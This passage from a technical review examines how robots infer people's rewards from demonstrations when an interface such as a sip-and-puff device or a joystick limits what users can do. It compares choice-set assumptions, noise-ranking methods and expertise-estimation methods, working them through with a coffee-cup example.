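Sometimes a device can express what a person wants, but the person enters a different command by mistake with their breath or hand. The sip-and-puff is especially prone to this because the user's breath controls both the arm's movement and mode switching. If a soft puff comes out too hard, the mode changes, and the next soft puff moves the arm in a direction the user did not intend. Gopinath and colleagues list other causes, including fatigue, stress and saliva in the straw.

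Barsoum, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observed such errors directly in *Curating User-Defined Interface Maps For Robot Teleoperation*. Ten people without motor impairments watched a robotic arm or a wheelchair move, said aloud which command they would use for that motion, and then issued it. Their spoken answers recorded the command they intended, which an ordinary demonstration does not. Across the devices, the most common errors were activating the wrong channel or direction and pausing before or after a command. Wrong activations were more common on the sip-and-puff device.

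Gopinath and colleagues had already put the problem into mathematics:

P(measured command | action) = Σ P(measured | intended) × P(intended | action), summed over the possible intended commands

The first factor describes slips, such as a soft puff that comes out hard. The second describes forgetting which breath produces which action. The team estimated both factors separately for each of ten participants. In one test, the screen named a breath and the participant had to produce it. In the other, the screen showed an action and the participant had to pick the breath. A program then used Bayesian updating to infer which action the person meant.

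The participants steered a simulated robot along set paths in 360 trials. Every path needed five mode switches, but without help people made up to three times as many. When the program replaced commands it classified as mistakes, they finished faster and made exactly five. When it only blocked those commands, they also made five but took longer than without help, probably because they had to stop and work out the right breath.

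However, this program needs information about what the person would sensibly do next in order to recognise a mistake. The researchers could easily supply it in the experiment because they had set the path. A reward learner does not have this information, because it has to infer what the person is trying to do. Nejati Javaremi and colleagues relaxed the requirement in their study of the two people with spinal cord injuries. Their program intervened only when a command would have caused a collision, on the assumption that a collision was unintended whatever the person's goal. There were no collisions with this help, against 13 without it, but the second participant's mode switches rose to 171 and 206.

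Loke and Argall (2025), in *Interface-level Intent Inference for Environment-agnostic Robot Teleoperation Assistance*, removed the need to know the task or the surroundings by training a neural network to infer the intended command directly from how a person's breath signal develops over time. In tests with people who had spinal cord injuries, the method reduced collisions, and participants preferred it to ordinary control. The method suits reward learning better because its correction doesn't presuppose a goal. But even if the network decoded every breath correctly, the sip-and-puff would still move the arm in only one direction at a time.

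### Impossible, costly and unreliable trajectories

These studies measure success, time and workload, mostly in small groups of students, novices and researchers. None of them maps which trajectories a particular person can produce. There is little direct evidence from people with motor impairments, and Argall co-authored both studies that tested sip-and-puff control with people with spinal cord injuries. A success rate also doesn't show why the other attempts failed. A trajectory may be impossible for the person, take too much effort, or be possible only unreliably, and the learner has to handle each case differently.

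The learner should leave impossible trajectories out of the assumed choice set, and therefore out of the normalising sum, as in the earlier calculation with only two tilts. The diagonal is impossible with a sip-and-puff, however practised or motivated the user is. If the learner includes it anyway, more demonstrations cannot correct the resulting error.

If the trajectory is possible but takes more effort, removing it would be a mistake, because the person did turn it down. They did so partly to save effort, so the learner should subtract that effort when it predicts their choice, using exp(β(r(ξ) − c(ξ))), where c(ξ) is the effort the trajectory takes for this person. The robot should leave c out when it plans its own motion, because it doesn't have to puff to switch modes.

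In the coffee example, suppose the user can reach 0 and 20 degrees, but only with so much mode switching that the effort subtracts a full point of reward, the difference between an upright cup and an empty one. The user shows 60 degrees. A robot that ignores the effort is 86% confident in "spill", as before, while one that includes it is 81% confident in "upright". A single demonstration of 20 degrees would bring the second robot to 99.7%. A user who can reach a better trajectory with extra effort can therefore still show that they want it, unlike a user who cannot reach it at all.

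When a trajectory is unreliable, the person chooses what to aim for but doesn't fully control the result. The learner then needs the probability of each result given each aim, much as Gopinath and colleagues calculate the probability of each measured command given the intended one. Suppose the user can hold the cup upright, but a stray command tips it to 60 degrees on two attempts out of three. If the user picks an aim by the usual formula, a robot given the slip rate assigns 76% probability to "upright" after seeing one spill.

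In this case, more demonstrations can help even a robot that doesn't account for slips. After one upright attempt and two spills, it assigns a 79% probability to "upright", because someone who wanted a spill would hardly ever hold the cup level. But the demonstrator has to succeed often enough. After one upright attempt and three spills, the robot assigns a 62% probability to "spill", and further attempts in that proportion raise it.

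Real success rates can be much lower than that. Barsoum and colleagues (2026) allowed up to 20 attempts at each task when they collected demonstrations. With the sip-and-puff, they got only one successful pour, with one of the researchers at the controls. They kept only the successful attempts for training, as Yamaguchi and colleagues did. The researchers could do this because they had set the tasks themselves. A robot that is still learning what the user wants cannot identify the failed attempts unless the user marks them.

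## Is it safer to assume too much ability or too little?

A designer rarely knows which trajectories a new user can produce, so the assumed choice set will usually include some the user can't produce or omit some they can. Two papers from 2020 disagree about which error is safer. Freedman and colleagues tentatively suggest leaning towards a large set, while Jonnavittula and Losey argue for a small one, which assumes people can do little more than they have shown. Both start from the same likelihood formula but consider different mistakes.

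### Five ways to get the set wrong

Freedman and colleagues classify mismatches by two properties. The first is whether the assumed set omits some of the person's real options, adds options the person doesn't have, or does both. The second is whether the person could perform the trajectory with the highest true reward in the two sets combined. The label starts with A if they could and with B if only the assumed set contains that trajectory. The table's examples use the coffee user, who wants the cup upright but can manage only 60 or 90 degrees.

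| Class | Assumed set compared with the real one | Can the person perform the best trajectory? | Example of assumed tilts | Mean regret in the simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | smaller | yes | 60° | 0.04 |
| A2 | larger | yes | 60°, 75°, 90° | −0.04 |
| A3 | leaves some out, adds others | yes | 60°, 75° | −0.001 |
| B2 | larger | no | 0°, 20°, 60°, 90° | 0.228 |
| B3 | leaves some out, adds others | no | 0°, 20°, 60° | 2.059 |

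There is no B1, because a set made up only of things the person can do cannot contain anything beyond their reach.

The regret figures come from simulations on four lava grids like the one described earlier, each 20 by 20 squares. A simulated person starts in the upper left corner and has 35 steps to reach a goal worth 2 points in the lower right. The robot is given this value and infers the weights on lava and time from one demonstration.

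The team created the choice sets by collecting every path that was optimal under at least one candidate reward, then drawing random subsets for the person and the robot. They drew six pairs per class on each grid, for a total of 24 cases per class. The person always demonstrated the best path in their own set. The robot then planned its route using the average of the candidate rewards, weighted by its posterior.

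Regret here is the true reward earned by a robot that knows the real set, minus the true reward earned by one that uses the assumed set. It can be negative, because a wrong assumption sometimes pushes the robot towards the right answer.

The advice to err on the large side rests mainly on two of these results. B3 has by far the highest regret, and adding the missing real options turns a B3 mismatch into the milder B2. In A2, where the assumed set is also too large, regret is slightly negative. But the averages are unreliable. The median regret was zero in every class. The worst B3 case had a regret of 24.7, half the total for all 24 cases, and the standard error of the B3 mean is about 1.3. The A2 mean of −0.04 has a standard error of about 0.1, so it could easily be chance. The simulations show that a B3 mismatch can be disastrous, but they provide little evidence of how often it is.

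B3 can be so harmful because the demonstration may be the worst option in the assumed set. This cannot happen in B2 if the person has at least two options, because the assumed set then includes an option they rejected. Suppose the robot assumes that the coffee user could have tilted the cup by 0, 20 or 60 degrees, and the user shows 60. The robot becomes 97% confident in "spill". If it adds 90 degrees to the set, its confidence drops to 86%, which is better but still wrong.

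### When the errors cancel out

Freedman and colleagues also prove that mistakes about the choice set can be harmless on average. The expected regret is exactly zero if swapping the person's set and the robot's set always gives an equally likely pair, and if the person chooses the same trajectory from either set.

The proof matches each pair of sets with its swapped version. Suppose a robot that assumes set X loses two points when the person's real set is Y. A robot that assumes Y when the real set is X then gains two points, because the demonstration is the same and the right and wrong assumptions have changed places. An equally likely gain therefore offsets every loss.

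The theorem covers A1 and A2 together, since swapping the sets turns one class into the other. The published figures for these two classes are exact mirror images, so the small benefit in A2 is not separate evidence for large sets. The same reasoning applies to A3, where swapping the sets gives another A3 pair. The reasoning fails for B2 and B3, because a person who really had the robot's assumed options would have demonstrated something better.

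Designers' mistakes are unlikely to be symmetric in this way. A learner that takes its assumed set from the arm's dynamics overestimates what every limited user can do, and no underestimates balance this out.

### The worst that can happen

Jonnavittula and Losey compare worst cases rather than averages. For their proofs, they assume that the person is perfectly rational (β grows without limit), that the robot's assumed set of trajectories contains the demonstration, and that no two trajectories earn the same reward. A candidate reward then gets a likelihood of 1 if it makes the demonstration the best trajectory in that set, and 0 otherwise.

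Under these assumptions, overestimating someone's ability can make the robot certain of the wrong reward (their Proposition 2). Suppose the user wants "upright" and the robot's other candidate is "hold at 60". Under both rewards, 60 degrees is the better of the user's two real options, so if the robot considers only those options, seeing the user choose 60 rules out neither reward. If the robot adds 0 degrees to the set, 60 is no longer the best choice under "upright". One demonstration of 60 then reduces the probability of "upright" to zero, and no later demonstration can raise it.

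A robot that underestimates someone's ability, by contrast, learns nothing in the worst case (Proposition 3). If it assumes the person could only have produced the demonstrated trajectory, that trajectory is the best available under every reward, and the robot is left with its prior. The economics paper *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2019) likewise notes that a choice from a set of one reveals nothing about preferences.

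Under the same assumptions, a robot that underestimates the person will never lower the probability of the true reward below its starting value. If the demonstration is the best of everything the person can do, it is also the best of any smaller set that includes it, so the true reward always has a likelihood of 1. This guarantee does not hold if the robot overestimates the person.

The value of this guarantee depends on what the robot does while it is unsure. If it can ask or wait, being unsure is much safer than being confidently wrong. If it has to act at once, it acts on its prior, which may also be wrong.

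### Does overestimating ability make a robot overconfident?

Jonnavittula and Losey claim more broadly in Proposition 1 that overestimating ability makes a robot too confident and underestimating it makes the robot too cautious, relative to one that knows the real set. They measure confidence by the Shannon entropy of the posterior. With two candidate rewards, entropy is 0 bits when the robot is certain and 1 bit when it considers them equally likely. When likelihoods are all or nothing, enlarging the assumed set can only rule out more rewards, so the remaining probability is spread over fewer of them.

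But fewer candidates are only guaranteed to mean lower entropy if they start with equal probability. Suppose the robot initially gives 98% to "upright" and 1% each to "hold at 60" and "hold at 70". All three are compatible with showing 60 degrees from the real set, so the entropy stays at 0.16 bits. If the robot overestimates the user and assumes all four tilts were possible, it rules out "upright" and is left with two equally likely candidates. This raises the entropy to 1 bit, so the robot becomes less confident.

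The experimental results conflict as well. Jonnavittula and Losey simulated users with various limits in four tasks, such as landing a spacecraft with slow reactions. Robots that assumed these users could demonstrate anything were overconfident across a range of β values. Freedman and colleagues found the opposite tendency in A2 and B2, the two classes where the assumed set contains the real set and more. In A2, the entropy was on average 0.256 higher than it should have been, more than five times the standard error.

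Both effects can occur when β is finite. In the coffee example, with β at 5 and equal priors on "upright" and "spill", a single demonstration of 60 degrees gives these results:

| Assumed tilts | Robot's conclusion | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 60°, 90° (the real set) | 84% "upright" | 0.63 bits |
| 20°, 60°, 90° | 62% "spill" | 0.96 bits |
| 0°, 20°, 60°, 90° | 86% "spill" | 0.59 bits |

Adding the unreachable 20-degree option makes the robot less confident than it should be, and adding the unreachable 0-degree option as well makes it slightly too confident. Each added option shifts probability from "upright" to "spill", so entropy rises as the two probabilities approach equality and falls again once "spill" is much more likely.

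High entropy therefore doesn't show that the robot is being careful. The robot that adds only 20 degrees already favours the wrong reward, and after ten demonstrations of 60 degrees it is 99% sure of that reward.

Extra options can also lower the robot's confidence when the person has demonstrated the best possible trajectory, as in A2. Suppose a user can tilt the cup by 0 or 60 degrees and shows 0. The robot is 97% confident in "upright", with an entropy of 0.22 bits. If it wrongly assumes the user could also have chosen 20 degrees, its confidence drops to 96% and the entropy rises to 0.25 bits. Someone who wants the cup upright would sometimes choose 20 degrees if they could, so the extra option makes a demonstration of 0 less likely under "upright". In the earlier stiff joystick example, the extra options made the robot more confident in the right answer because they were much worse than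 the demonstration.

### Which extra options do the damage?

The earlier calculation showed that unreachable options mislead the robot when the person would have preferred them. Hoegerman and Losey (2023), in *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, prove that as β grows, a learner can replace the normalising sum with its largest term and still reach almost the same conclusions. When β is large, the penalty factor from the coffee example therefore depends mainly on the gap between the best trajectory in the assumed set and the best one the person can perform.

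Under "upright", an upright cup scores 0 and the user's best attempt scores −0.67. With β at 5, this gap alone gives a penalty factor of exp(−5 × 0.67), or about 0.036, close to the exact value of 0.031. Under "spill", the best tilt is 90 degrees, which the user can reach, so there is no gap and almost no penalty.

Economists reach the same conclusion about consumers. Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2020), in *A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity*, derive the same penalty factor and simulate 1,000 consumers who choose repeatedly from up to five products. They remove the favourite product from the choice sets of 10% of consumers, then estimate preferences as if everyone had all five. The estimated weight on the product's attribute, whose true value is 2, is too low by 0.35 when the missing favourite is slightly better than the next product, and by 0.74 when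 it is much better. The estimate still has the correct sign, probably because the other 90% do have their favourite, but a robot learning from one limited user has no other users' choices to offset the error.

This explains much of the disagreement over large and small sets. A large set is less likely to leave out worse trajectories that the person could have performed but rejected, while a small set is less likely to include better ones that they could not perform. The coffee user's case requires avoiding both errors. In the B3 example, adding 90 degrees still leaves the robot favouring "spill", and removing 0 and 20 degrees instead leaves it with 50% confidence in "upright". Making both changes gives the real set and raises that confidence to 84%.

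The classification by Freedman and colleagues can obscure the benefit of removing options, because which trajectory counts as best depends partly on what the robot assumes. Keeping the cup upright counts as best only while the assumed set includes it. Once the robot drops 0 and 20 degrees, 60 degrees becomes the best trajectory in both the assumed set and the demonstrator's actual set, and a B mismatch becomes an A mismatch or disappears. Mean regret was 0.228 in B2 and close to zero in all three A classes, so the simulations also support removing unreachable options.

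Nobody can sort trajectories into better and worse without knowing the true reward, which the robot is trying to learn. Jonnavittula and Losey instead look for alternatives that are similar to the demonstration or simpler to produce. This works for the coffee user because keeping the cup level takes more control than letting it tilt. It can fail if what the person wants is also easy to do.

### What it costs to assume too little

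Suppose a skilled user could hold the cup at any of the four angles but deliberately tilts it to 60 degrees to pour the coffee into a flask. A robot that assumes only 60 and 90 degrees were possible treats the tilt as an attempt to avoid 90 degrees. If the only goals it considers are "upright" and "spill", it becomes 84% confident that the user wanted the cup upright.

Adding "hold at 60" as a candidate doesn't solve the problem, because a choice between 60 and 90 can't distinguish it from "upright". If the robot starts out treating "upright" as twice as likely as "hold at 60", because most people want their cups level, that ratio will be the same after a hundred demonstrations, and the robot will keep the cup level and never pour. With a prior of 50% for "upright" and 25% for each of the other two candidates, a single demonstration would raise "hold at 60" to 78% if the assumed set included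 all four tilts.

A small set can also mislead the robot when people make mistakes, a case the proof of Proposition 3 excludes. Suppose a user can manage all four tilts and wants the cup upright, but slips and shows 20 degrees. If the robot assumes that only 0 and 20 were possible, it becomes 75% confident in "spill". With the full set, it would be 93% confident in "upright", because 20 degrees is still much better than the 60 or 90 the user could have shown. So a smaller set isn't automatically safer, although more demonstrations would help in this case, since the user shows 0 about three times as often as 20.

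Economists had to correct a similar mistake about small sets. Crawford and colleagues stated in their survey that it is safe to estimate preferences from any part of the real choice set. Guevara (2022), in *A Note on "A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity"*, showed that this is generally untrue, because the result also depends on how the researcher picks the smaller set. Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2022), in *Correction for Craword, Griffith and Iaria (2021)*, accepted the point and added the condition that the smaller set must be the same whichever of its members the person chose.

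A set built from simpler alternatives to the demonstration breaks this condition. If the user shows 60 degrees, the set might contain 60 and 90, but if they show 90, it contains only 90. The demonstration is therefore always the least tilted option in its set. A person who wants the robot to spill the coffee cannot teach this with a single demonstration, because showing 90 teaches the robot nothing and showing 60 counts as evidence for "upright".

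The practical harm may be modest in some settings. Crawford and colleagues report that estimates that broke the condition did about as well in their simulations as those that met it. The choice of set still mattered in their data on real purchases of chocolate bars, where the true price coefficient is unknown. This coefficient measures how strongly a higher price puts buyers off. Its average was −1.74 when they assumed that people considered every product, and −0.78 when they counted only products each person had bought before.

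*Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (Sagheb and Losey, 2025), a later paper from Losey's laboratory, studies robots that copy actions directly instead of inferring a reward. For each demonstrated action, the robot considers all actions within a certain distance that the person might have meant. At a distance of zero it copies every mistake, and at very large distances it can ignore what the person showed. Intermediate distances work best, with larger ones for novices. The right size for a reward learner's choice set also depends on the teacher's skill, but the paper's recommended sizes do not carry over, because that set contains alternatives the person may have rejected rather than actions they may have intended.

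### Waiting for people to reveal their limits

Each demonstration shows the robot one more thing the person can do, but Jonnavittula and Losey argue in Proposition 4 that the robot would have to watch for too long before it could stop guessing at the rest. People demonstrate what they want the robot to do, so they seldom show it their worst options.

They scale the rewards in the real set to run from 0 to 1. If the set has n trajectories, the probability that N demonstrations include one with the lowest reward is at most:

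1 − [(n − 2 + exp(β)) / (n − 1 + exp(β))]^N

With two options and β at 5, the chance that 50 demonstrations include the worse option is at most 29%. Raising that chance to 95% would take nearly 450 demonstrations.

These figures depend on the two options being a full point apart. In the four-tilt example, 60 and 90 degrees differ by only a third of a point, so the user shows 90 on about 16% of attempts and has an 82% chance of showing it within ten. Waiting works reasonably well for options the user finds almost as good, but badly for the ones they most want to avoid, and the robot would learn the most about what they want from those.

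Data from many people can make waiting more practical. *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set* (Guevara, 2026) simulated 1,000 people who each considered only 10 of 100 options. The estimated ratio between two preference weights was off by 32% when the model included all 100 options for everyone, and by 0.77% when it included only the options each person had considered. When Guevara instead built each person's set from their latest choice and five earlier ones, the error was 4.6%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. With 40 earlier choices, it fell to 0.77%, even though almost nobody had yet chosen all ten of their options.

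So the model can estimate preferences well without data on everyone's full set of options. But Guevara's proof assumes that each person's options and preferences stay the same across occasions, and that there are many people and many past choices. When the attributes of the options changed between occasions, using five earlier choices gave an error of 13%. A robot whose only user shows 60 degrees every time gains nothing from this method, because its set never grows beyond that one tilt.

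The robot could also ask for the demonstrations it needs, as in *Robots That Know What to Ask*. The method looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, tells the person which ones it is unsure about, and requests new demonstrations that address them. It assumes the person has deliberately controlled any feature that hardly varies, so it could miss the coffee user's problem. A user who can never get the cup below 60 degrees may show almost the same tilt every time.

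## How can a learner estimate what a person could have done?

People rarely demonstrate their worst options, so Jonnavittula and Losey generate them by altering the user's demonstrations into trajectories the user could probably have produced with less care or effort.

### Building a choice set from the demonstrations

The algorithm has four steps:

1. Collect the user's demonstrations.
2. Put them in the assumed choice set.
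3. Generate altered versions of each demonstration and add those to the set.
4. Update the probability of each candidate reward with the usual likelihood, using only this set in the normalising sum.

The simplest alteration adds noise to the trajectory, giving ξ′ = ξ + Aσ, where σ is a random disturbance and A sets the shape of the bend it causes in the path. This imitates small slips, such as pushing the joystick up instead of right.

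Two other alterations work on the user's commands. If U is the sequence of commands u¹, u² and so on, then g(U) is the trajectory they produce. For a version with sparser input, the algorithm solves:

U* = arg min ‖ξ − g(U)‖² + λ‖U‖₁²

In words, it looks for commands that keep the arm close to the demonstrated path while using as little input as possible. The first term is the squared distance from the demonstration, ‖U‖₁ is the total size of all the commands, and λ sets how much the algorithm cares about saving input. For a version with steadier input, it solves:

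U* = arg min ‖ξ − g(U)‖² + λ Σ‖uᵗ − uᵗ⁻¹‖²

This version penalizes changes from one command to the next, so it imitates a user who holds the joystick still instead of alternating between moving the cup and straightening it. Both versions add the trajectory g(U*) to the set. When λ is zero, the algorithm reproduces the demonstration. As λ grows, the sparser version approaches no commands and the steadier version approaches one command held throughout.

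Suppose that carrying the cup tips it to 90 degrees unless the user corrects it, and that each unit of correction reduces the tilt by 10 degrees. The coffee user manages three units and ends at 60 degrees. If only the final tilt matters, the sparser version minimises (10s − 30)² + λs², where s is the amount of correction, which gives s = 300/(100 + λ). The last column gives the robot's confidence when the set contains only the demonstration and this variant, with β = 5 and equal priors on "upright" and "spill".

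| λ | Units of correction | Tilt of the variant | Confidence in "upright" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 60° | 50% |
| 50 | 2 | 70° | 64% |
| 200 | 1 | 80° | 75% |
| very large | 0 | 90° | 84% |

The robot favours "upright" for any λ above zero, but λ determines how strongly. Jonnavittula and Losey acknowledge that someone has to tune such settings and that the right values may depend on the environment.

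### How the robot can do better than its teacher

All the useful variants in this example tilt the cup more than the user's 60 degrees. With all four tilts in the set, the weight on tilt stopped changing once the model's average reached 60 degrees. When 60 is the smallest tilt in the set, the average stays above 60 however negative the weight becomes, so the weight keeps falling until the prior stops it.

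The robot learns that less tilt is better by comparing only the tilts the user can manage. It then chooses its own motion from everything the arm can do, so it carries the cup at 0 degrees.

Extrapolating beyond the demonstration also depends on the form of the reward. If the reward is linear in tilt, a preference for 60 over 90 implies a preference for 0 over 60. But the same preference is also consistent with a reward for holding the tilt at 60, so the designer has to exclude that reward or give it a low prior.

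Noise alone may not provide the contrast the robot needs. If the disturbance is equally likely to tilt the cup to 50 or 70 degrees, the demonstration is in the middle of the set and the robot's confidence stays at 50%. The user also can't produce the 50-degree version, which is in the set only because the noise formula changes the path directly, without going through the user's commands. If g is an accurate model of the device, the other two formulas generate only motions that some sequence of commands would produce.

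### Tests with simulated and human users

Jonnavittula and Losey first tried the algorithm on simulated people, each with a different limit:

| Task | What the simulated person wants | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Lavaworld | to steer a point to a goal without touching lava | sees only the area near the point |
| Cartpole | to keep a pole balanced on a moving cart | can change the input only every so often |
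| Lander | to land a spacecraft on the moon | can change the input only every so often |
| Swarm | to get three cars through an obstacle course | can steer only one car at a time, though all three keep moving |

For each task, they wrote a short list of candidate rewards by hand and varied how reliably the simulated person chose the better option. They compared their algorithm with a robot that was given the real choice set, one that assumed the person could demonstrate anything, and one that added only noisy variants. Their algorithm identified what the person wanted in all four environments, though with less certainty than the robot that was given the real set. They present these results as graphs and give no numbers in the text.

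In the user study, ten Virginia Tech students, with an average age of 22, used a two-axis joystick to steer an arm with seven joints. They each gave three to five demonstrations of three tasks. One was to drop rubbish into a bin behind an obstacle. The arm had to turn to get round it, but the joystick controlled only the hand's position. Another was to stack a marker precisely while the researchers added noise to the arm's motion. The last was to carry a cup of coffee upright, using controls that also tilted the cup when moving it across the table.

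This time the robot chose from a continuous range of weights instead of a short list. The researchers measured how far the inferred weights were from the true ones, and the regret compared with the best possible trajectory. The robot that assumed users could demonstrate anything learned to copy their flawed attempts. Adding noisy variants was not enough to reveal what users meant. The full algorithm had lower error and regret, though the paper again shows this only in charts. In a survey with a seven-point scale, participants rated it above both alternatives on questions such as whether the robot had learned their goal and whether they would trust it (p < 0.01), and one called it "the only one I would trust".

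The experimenters built the limit into every task, so they knew what participants wanted and what stood in the way. This made the test clear, but it also made the algorithm's central assumption nearly true. Jonnavittula and Losey say they implicitly treat the demonstrations as the limits of what the user can do. The study included no task in which a participant could easily have done better but chose not to, so it cannot show how often the algorithm would wrongly correct a deliberate choice. The participants were also students facing an artificial obstacle, and the tasks didn't test whether sparser and steadier commands match the alternatives available to someone with a tremor or a weak grip.

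### Ranking trajectories by added noise

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduces D-REX, an earlier method that relies on noise alone. D-REX first trains a policy to reproduce the demonstrated actions (behavioural cloning). It then runs this policy repeatedly, replacing a growing share of its actions with random ones, and ranks the resulting trajectories from least noise (best) to most (worst). Finally, it fits a reward to the ranking and trains a new policy on that reward.

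For each pair of trajectories, the fitted reward gives the probability that the less noisy one is better:

P(ξ₁ better than ξ₂) = exp(r(ξ₁)) / (exp(r(ξ₁)) + exp(r(ξ₂)))

This is the Boltzmann-rational formula with β at 1 and a choice set of two. Jonnavittula and Losey therefore treat D-REX as one instance of their approach, in which all the alternatives come from noise. The method gives negative weights to features that become more common as noise increases and positive weights to features that become rarer, and it ignores features that noise doesn't change. The noise-only robot in their experiments was a modified D-REX without the ranking, so those results don't show how the original method would have performed.

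D-REX assumes that the demonstrations are better than random behaviour and that adding noise makes them worse. These assumptions can fail in the coffee example, where a robot that picks among the four tilts at random averages 42.5 degrees, which is better than the user's 60. Adding noise therefore reduces the average tilt, and D-REX would conclude that tilting is good. If the noise instead picked only between 60 and 90 degrees, the average would rise towards 75 and D-REX would reach the right conclusion. D-REX's conclusion depends on whose options the noise is drawn from, so using it still raises the question of what the user could have done. A real arm that jerked about at random would probably spill everything, which makes the assumptions safer in practice than in this example.

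Brown and colleagues tested two simulated robots and seven Atari games and found that, as assumed, performance fell almost steadily as they added noise. The final policies beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks, with a gain of 77% on the one-legged Hopper robot. The exception was Pong, where the policy lost by 9.5 points on average, while the best demonstration had won by 14. The paper mentions people with physical impairments and people who struggle with remote control as reasons for the work, but its demonstrators were partially trained programs whose shortcomings came from too little training. The results therefore provide little evidence about users whom an interface prevents from doing better.

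Later work relaxes the assumption about noise. *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (2020) argues that the fixed ranking biases the reward, and estimates from data how performance changes with noise. It reports beating D-REX by 87.5% on average over three robotics tasks. According to *Distance-rank Aware Sequential Reward Learning for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations* (2023), the estimate is an S-shaped curve with four parameters. *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (2021) looks for systematic ways to make trajectories worse, since a robot that walks backwards can earn less than one that moves at random. These refinements order bad behaviour better, but they still start from the demonstrator's behaviour.

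### Estimating each demonstrator's skill

When a robot has recordings from several people, it can try to work out who is good at the task. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, give each person a skill score ρ between 0 and 1, which can vary from one situation to another. Their model for a choice among separate actions is:

P(action) = ρ × P(action under the best policy) + (1 − ρ) / number of actions

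A score of 1 means that a person follows the best policy, and a score of 0 means that they act at random. The method needs to know who gave each demonstration but not how skilled they are. It finds the policy and the scores together by choosing the ones that make the recorded actions most probable. Because it learns a policy instead of a reward, it cannot plan for new circumstances as a reward learner can.

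Because the scores vary by situation, the method can combine people's strengths. In one experiment, three simulated demonstrators had each mastered a different one of three tasks and acted almost at random in the other two. The learned policy scored 0.70 on average, while the best demonstrator scored 0.44. On recordings of six people using a robot arm to put a square nut on a rod, the method averaged 66.4% success over various subsets of the data, compared with 61.6% for the best comparable method that ignored who gave each demonstration. With all the recordings, the two methods tied at 78%. In chess endgames, estimated skill rose with the players' ratings, from 0.921 in the lowest fifth to 0.933 in the highest.

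The score measures how erratic someone is, and a person with a fixed limitation may not be erratic. Suppose the coffee user shows 60 degrees five times, and the robot considers four tilts, one of which is always correct. If the correct tilt is 0, each demonstration must be a random action, so the probability of all five is at most (1/4)⁵, or about one in a thousand. If the correct tilt is 60, the probability can be as high as 1. The method therefore treats the user as an expert at holding the cup at 60 degrees.

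Adding demonstrators who use the same joystick makes this worse. If four of them each show a tilt of 60 five times and a fifth person with full control shows 0 five times, the recordings are about a billion times more probable if the correct tilt is 60 than if it is 0. The only person who can do the task then gets the lowest score. Similarly, a sip-and-puff user can be as skilled with that device as anyone has ever been and still be unable to move the cup diagonally.

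*Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2024) extends the idea to reward learning. The method gives each person i their own β, which measures how consistently they choose, and their own bias εᵢ, which measures how far the reward they seem to pursue departs from the shared one. The person's apparent weights are θ + εᵢ, where θ is common to everyone. Unlike the single skill score, this can describe a consistent shortcoming. In a grid task with five simulated demonstrators, the method improved on standard inverse reinforcement learning by 30.3% on average.

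However, the researchers drew those biases at random around zero, so they tended to cancel out, whereas an interface pushes all its users in the same direction. If everyone with the coffee user's joystick seems to like tilting, the method will tend to attribute that shared pattern to θ rather than to individual biases. Beliaev and Pedarsani also acknowledge that other values of θ can fit the data as well as the true one, so they can't guarantee that the method will find it. The method could even set θ to zero and explain everyone's behaviour by their biases, so they penalise large biases to discourage this.

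*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) models everyone as mixing the same good policy with the same bad one in different proportions, rather than assuming that bad actions are random. A program learns to guess which person produced each action. If an action is more typical of one person than another, that difference shows which of the two policies it came from, so the method works only if people differ in skill. The method alone does not identify which policy is the good one. For that, an expert checks a few actions, and Pan and colleagues find that a single check is enough.

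In their tests, six simulated demonstrators took between 5% and 15% of their actions from the good policy. On a simulated four-legged robot, the method scored 5,932, compared with 1,377 for the 2022 skill-score method and 6,766 for the good policy. That is an impressive recovery from poor data, but every demonstrator took some good actions. The coffee user never holds the cup at 0 degrees, so the method could at best distinguish 60 degrees from 90 using this user's recordings.

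### Allowing for a known shortfall

Another approach keeps every trajectory in the assumed set and allows the person to fall short of the best one. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) ask the designer to specify how far below the best possible reward each demonstrator might fall. The robot keeps every reward function under which all the demonstrators stay within these limits.

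In the coffee example, 60 degrees falls short of the best tilt by 0.67 under "upright", by 0.33 under "spill" and by 0 under "hold at 60". If the designer declares a limit of 0.7, the robot keeps all three rewards and learns nothing. If the designer overestimates what the user can do and declares 0.5, the robot rejects "upright", the true reward, and keeps the two wrong ones. Suppose another person who wants the same thing uses a better device and shows 20 degrees, with a declared limit of 0.25. The shortfall is then 0.22 under "upright", 0.78 under "spill" and 0.44 under "hold at 60", so the robot keeps only "upright".

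A learner can infer rewards more accurately by combining demonstrations from people with different gaps in their ability, even if none of them performs perfectly. Kim and colleagues tested this on a grid with 20 portals, where each simulated demonstrator knew how to use only one. They measured error as how far the truly best behaviour fell short under the inferred reward. Their method's error fell from 0.389 for one demonstrator to 0.043 for 20, while a standard method that assumed Boltzmann-rational choices barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550. They also proved that ranking methods and methods that give each person a different β can remain wrong by a fixed amount on data from which their method recovers the right rewards almost exactly.

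This works because the demonstrators are limited in different ways. Twenty people using the same joystick would share most of their limitations, so a twentieth recording of a tilted cup would rule out little that the first had not. When nobody knows the true limits, Kim and colleagues suggest treating the declared limits as tuning parameters, starting with loose values and tightening them gradually. For the coffee user, tightening the limit below 0.67 would exclude the truth.

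### What the designer has to supply

| Method | What it needs | What must be true of the person |
|---|---|---|
| Jonnavittula and Losey | a model of how commands move the robot; settings for noise, λ and β | the demonstrations are about the best they can do |
| Brown and colleagues | a robot or simulator for noisy trials; a range of noise levels | noise would make their behaviour worse |
| Beliaev and colleagues | recordings labelled by person | mistakes are random |
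| Beliaev and Pedarsani | recordings labelled by person; a penalty on biases | biases differ between people |
| Pan and colleagues | people of differing skill; at least one expert check | some of their actions are already good |
| Kim and colleagues | several people; a limit on each one's shortfall | the declared limits are correct |

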